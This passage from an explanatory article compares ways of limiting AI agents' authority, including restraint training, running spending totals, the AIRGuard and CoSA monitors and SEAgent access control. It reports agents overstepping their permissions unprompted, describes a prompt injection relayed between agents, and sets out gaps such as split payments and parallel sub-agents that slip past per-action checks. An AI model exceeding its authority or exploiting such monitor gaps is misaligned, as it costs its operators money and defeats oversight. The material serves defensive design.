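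The classifier also needs a task description that an attacker hasn't influenced. If it reads the accountant's own words before the agent opens any mail, a hostile invoice can't affect the access the classifier grants. But if an orchestrator writes the description after reading the invoice, the description may already include the payment, and Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would then grant too much access.

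### Training an agent to use less

Tu and Tu tried to train the restraint into the agent itself. In August 2026 they published results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that they had trained on 1,500 simulated tasks. They rate each action from 0 to 1 on six dimensions: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once, and leaving lasting effects. Each task has a required level on every dimension, and the training penalises whatever goes beyond it:

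excess = max(highest level reached − level required, 0)

A task that asks only for a suggested bug fix requires no changes to data. If an agent edits the file anyway and the edit rates 0.6 for data changes, the agent's excess on that dimension is 0.6.

On 500 new tasks, the share of runs that succeeded safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, and the share with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. The drop in excess authority can account for at most 3.77 of the 34.12 points gained, so most of the improvement came from the agent doing the tasks correctly more often, not from greater restraint. It is encouraging that the agent became more restrained here without completing fewer tasks.

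Tu and Tu also selected the best of three training runs. That run reached 97.63% on a smaller set of tasks, while the other two reached about 86%. On ToolPrivBench, training barely changed the rate of over-privileged choices under the normal prompt, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Training on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on that benchmark, lowered the rate to 38.05%. Training seems to have reduced over-privileged choices mostly in situations similar to the training tasks.

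*SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorization in context, supports using a program outside the model to enforce the refusals a program can check, and using training to reduce failures on requests the user has authorized.

### When permitted steps exceed a total

Tu and Tu's measure is the highest level that any action reaches, so a hundred identical payments score no higher than one. Limits on single actions also don't account for repetition.

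Suppose an agent may pay bills of up to 1,000 euros each. Twenty payments of 900 euros all pass that check, and the company loses 18,000 euros. To prevent this, it could add a monthly limit of 5,000 euros. If x₁ to xₙ are this month's payments, the system allows payment n only if:

xₙ ≤ 1,000 and x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ 5,000

The fifth payment brings the total to 4,500 euros. The sixth would bring it to 5,400, so the system refuses it, although it looks exactly like the first.

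Reading data works the same way. A support agent needs to open one customer's record to answer that customer's question. If it opens a different record every 30 seconds, it will have read 2,880 records after a day. Each read is within its access, but together they amount to a copy of a small company's customer list. The limit should apply to the number of different customers whose records the agent opens, and it should depend on how many of them asked a question.

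Delegation makes limits on total spending harder to enforce. An orchestrator with a limit of 5,000 euros could give each of four sub-agents the same limit. Each handover satisfies attenuation, because no sub-agent has a higher limit than the orchestrator, but together the sub-agents can spend 20,000 euros. To prevent this, the orchestrator has to divide its limit among the sub-agents, or all the agents have to count their spending against one shared limit.

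A shared counter must also reserve the money before each payment. If the agents have spent 4,500 euros and two of them check the balance at the same moment, both can pay 400 euros and take the total to 5,300. If the limit resets each month, an agent could also pay 4,900 euros on 31 March and the same again on 1 April. A limit on the rolling 30-day total would block the second payment.

A limit on total spending can also block legitimate payments. In a month with 7,000 euros of genuine bills, an agent with a limit of 5,000 euros will leave some unpaid until a person steps in. The right limit depends on the company's normal spending, which the user's request doesn't include.

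### Combinations that depend on order

Some limits apply to combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Noyan tested three rules that remove one permission of a risky pair before the task starts. The rules added nothing when the prediction step was working. When it was switched off, they reduced the weighted access of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6.0% to 31.1% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

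Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the pair that triggered the rule. A monitor that stepped in only when an agent had used one permission and tried to use the other could have let those tasks through. It would need a record of what the agent had already done. Noyan didn't test such a monitor, but these numbers are a good argument for one.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa build this kind of memory into their proposal. An agent starts with a small set of rights and borrows others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. Borrowing gets more expensive as the agent comes closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to send things out or change them. With k of the three already present, the price multiplier is:

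s = 1 / (1 − k/3)

This gives 1.5 for one and 3 for two, and the agent can't obtain the third at all. Sensitive data still counts as present in the session after the agent has returned the right to read it, because what the agent read may still be in its memory.

The budget limits how long an agent holds extra rights, but not how much money it spends or how many records it reads while it has them. An agent that can make payments for one minute could make one payment or fifty, so a company would also need to track the running total. Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested the proposal in experiments yet, and they leave open whether agents would actually save their budget.

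### AIRGuard's ledger

In *AIRGuard*, Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe and test a monitor that keeps such a record. AIRGuard checks each tool call before it runs. It works out what the current step may do from the authority for the whole task, and a step can have less authority than the task but never more. It then records in a ledger the action, the authority in force, the trust given to the source and the target, the estimated risk, the decision and the observed effect.

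AIRGuard uses the ledger in later decisions. It becomes stricter when the entries match a known pattern, such as reading a secret and then contacting the network, or writing a script and then running it. The table shows results on 150 tasks from DTap, the benchmark with simulated office services.

| Model | Attack success without and with AIRGuard | Benign tasks completed without and with AIRGuard |
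|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% → 6% | 94% → 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% → 1% | 90% → 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% → 4% | 86% → 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% → 3% | 90% → 78% |

With Sonnet, AIRGuard prevented attacks in 6% of the malicious tasks but also stopped the agent from completing 18% of the benign ones. That tradeoff could be worth it for an agent that handles payments, but few people would accept it for one that sorts newsletters. On AgentTrap, a benchmark of hostile skills, benign task completion fell by at most four points, and attack success against Sonnet fell from 36.3% to 5.5%. Putting the same policy in the prompt without enforcing it had little effect. On the DTap tasks, it lowered attack success against GPT-5.4-mini only from 22% to 17%.

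Qin and colleagues didn't test AIRGuard without the ledger, so nobody knows how much the history contributes. In three attacks that they trace step by step, the monitor refused single actions that went beyond the agent's authority, which doesn't require any memory of earlier actions. In one of them, the agent was allowed to read, write and reply, so AIRGuard stopped it from running a script. The patterns in the paper also describe kinds of action, not amounts. The ledger could be used to keep a running total of payments, but somebody would have to add a rule for that.

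### Mandatory access control

Under mandatory access control, a central policy applies to every program, and the programs can't change it. Ji and colleagues use this approach in SEAgent, which keeps a graph of how information has passed between users, agents, tools and databases. Before each tool call, SEAgent checks the graph against a list of forbidden paths.

In the paper's example, a user asks one agent to read a text message. The message contains an order to uninstall Slack, which the agent passes to a second agent that manages the phone's settings. The second agent's call looks normal on its own, but SEAgent blocks it because the graph shows a path from an outside message to a sensitive change.

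In SEAgent, someone must first label every tool by what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive it is, and how private and reliable its results are. The rules refer to these labels, so a new tool needs labels but no new rules. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action. Ji and colleagues report that none of the attacks in their benchmarks succeeded and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without protection.

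SEAgent would be poor at limiting the total of many small payments. Its rules can test paths, labels and the text of arguments, but they cannot add up amounts. SEAgent also clears the graph after each request and restores only the earlier events that a language model selects as relevant to the next one. This prevents an old web search from blocking an unrelated task, but it would also remove any payment the model doesn't select.

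ToolPrivBench and the tidy-up example show that agents can exceed their privilege without an attacker prompting them, although Ji and colleagues assume that they don't. An agent that reads nothing hostile and picks the most powerful tool on its own may never create a forbidden path.

### The CoSA guard

*CoSA*, by Zheng and colleagues, describes a guard that checks an agent's next action against the history and the task's policy. The guard steps in only before the agent sends data out, makes a lasting change or runs code. It then checks whether the data may go to that destination and whether someone has authorized this action on this target. Fixed rules handle the clear cases, and GPT-5 interprets ambiguous text.

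They tested the guard on 72 recruiting tasks with five models, using the enlarged skill sets that had led agents to break policy so often. Violations fell from 65.28% of 360 runs to 6.67%. On matched tasks with proper authorization, completion fell from 66.67% to 65.00%, and the guard wrongly blocked something in 3.33% of runs. This is a much better tradeoff than AIRGuard's on the DTap tasks, though the two tests are too different for a direct comparison.

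The guard's own blocks account for only part of the improvement. Without the guard, 235 runs ended in a violation, but with it only 139 runs reached a risky action that could have taken effect. The guard stopped 115 of those (about 83%) and missed 24. The other 221 runs with the guard never reached such an action, including 70 of the 72 runs with Qwen3.6; the guard blocked the remaining two. Chance variation between runs or a change in how agents behaved around the guard may explain the drop from 235 to 139.

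Completion changed little overall, but the effect varied by model. With the guard, Qwen3.6's completion rate on authorized tasks rose by 8.33 percentage points, while the rates for DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3 each fell by 8.33 points. All the wrong blocks happened with DeepSeek-V4 and MiniMax-M3. The test covered one department and one harness, and agents failed a third of the authorized tasks even without a guard.

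### Who writes the policy

Each of these systems relies on information that somebody has to supply before the agent acts.

| System | What it needs in advance | Who supplied it in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Noyan's prediction | A list of permissions and 500 labelled example tasks | A language model labelled the tasks from a company policy, and an expert checked the labels |
| AIRGuard | The task's authority, trust labels and risky patterns | The user's task and the researchers' policy |
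| SEAgent | Labels for every tool, agent and database, and forbidden paths | A model proposed labels, people checked them, and the researchers wrote the rules |
| CoSA guard | Authorization records and limits on where data may go | The researchers, for each task |
| Running total | An amount, a period and a definition of what counts | Nobody yet |

SEAgent needs the least information about the individual task, which makes it easy to deploy. For the same reason, its rule against sensitive changes after the agent has read outside text would block the payment of a genuine invoice. A developer could change the rule so that SEAgent asks the user instead. But if the user then chose "always allow this pattern", SEAgent would also allow later payments that fit the pattern, including an attacker's. The CoSA guard avoids this problem because it has a record of what the user authorized for each task,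 although in a real office somebody would have to keep those records accurate.

Having a model guess the limits from context is less work, but the guesses are unreliable. Tu and Tu report that the classifier that approves actions in Claude Code's auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's own test. In an outside test, it missed up to 81%. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) distinguishes giving such a checker facts about the object, such as which files a command would delete, from telling it which actions the user permits on that object. According to the paper's title, stating the scope explicitly makes the checks more accurate.

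Neither the accountant nor the company that runs the agent can write the whole statement alone. The accountant knows why the agent is paying bills but not what each tool can access. The company knows the tools and its normal monthly spending but doesn't see each request in advance. The company could set the totals and forbidden combinations once, then let the accountant tighten these limits for each task. The sentence "Pay the listed suppliers, up to 1,000 euros each and 5,000 this month" covers the purpose, the arguments and the total. Somebody still has to decide whether a refund frees up part of the 5,000.
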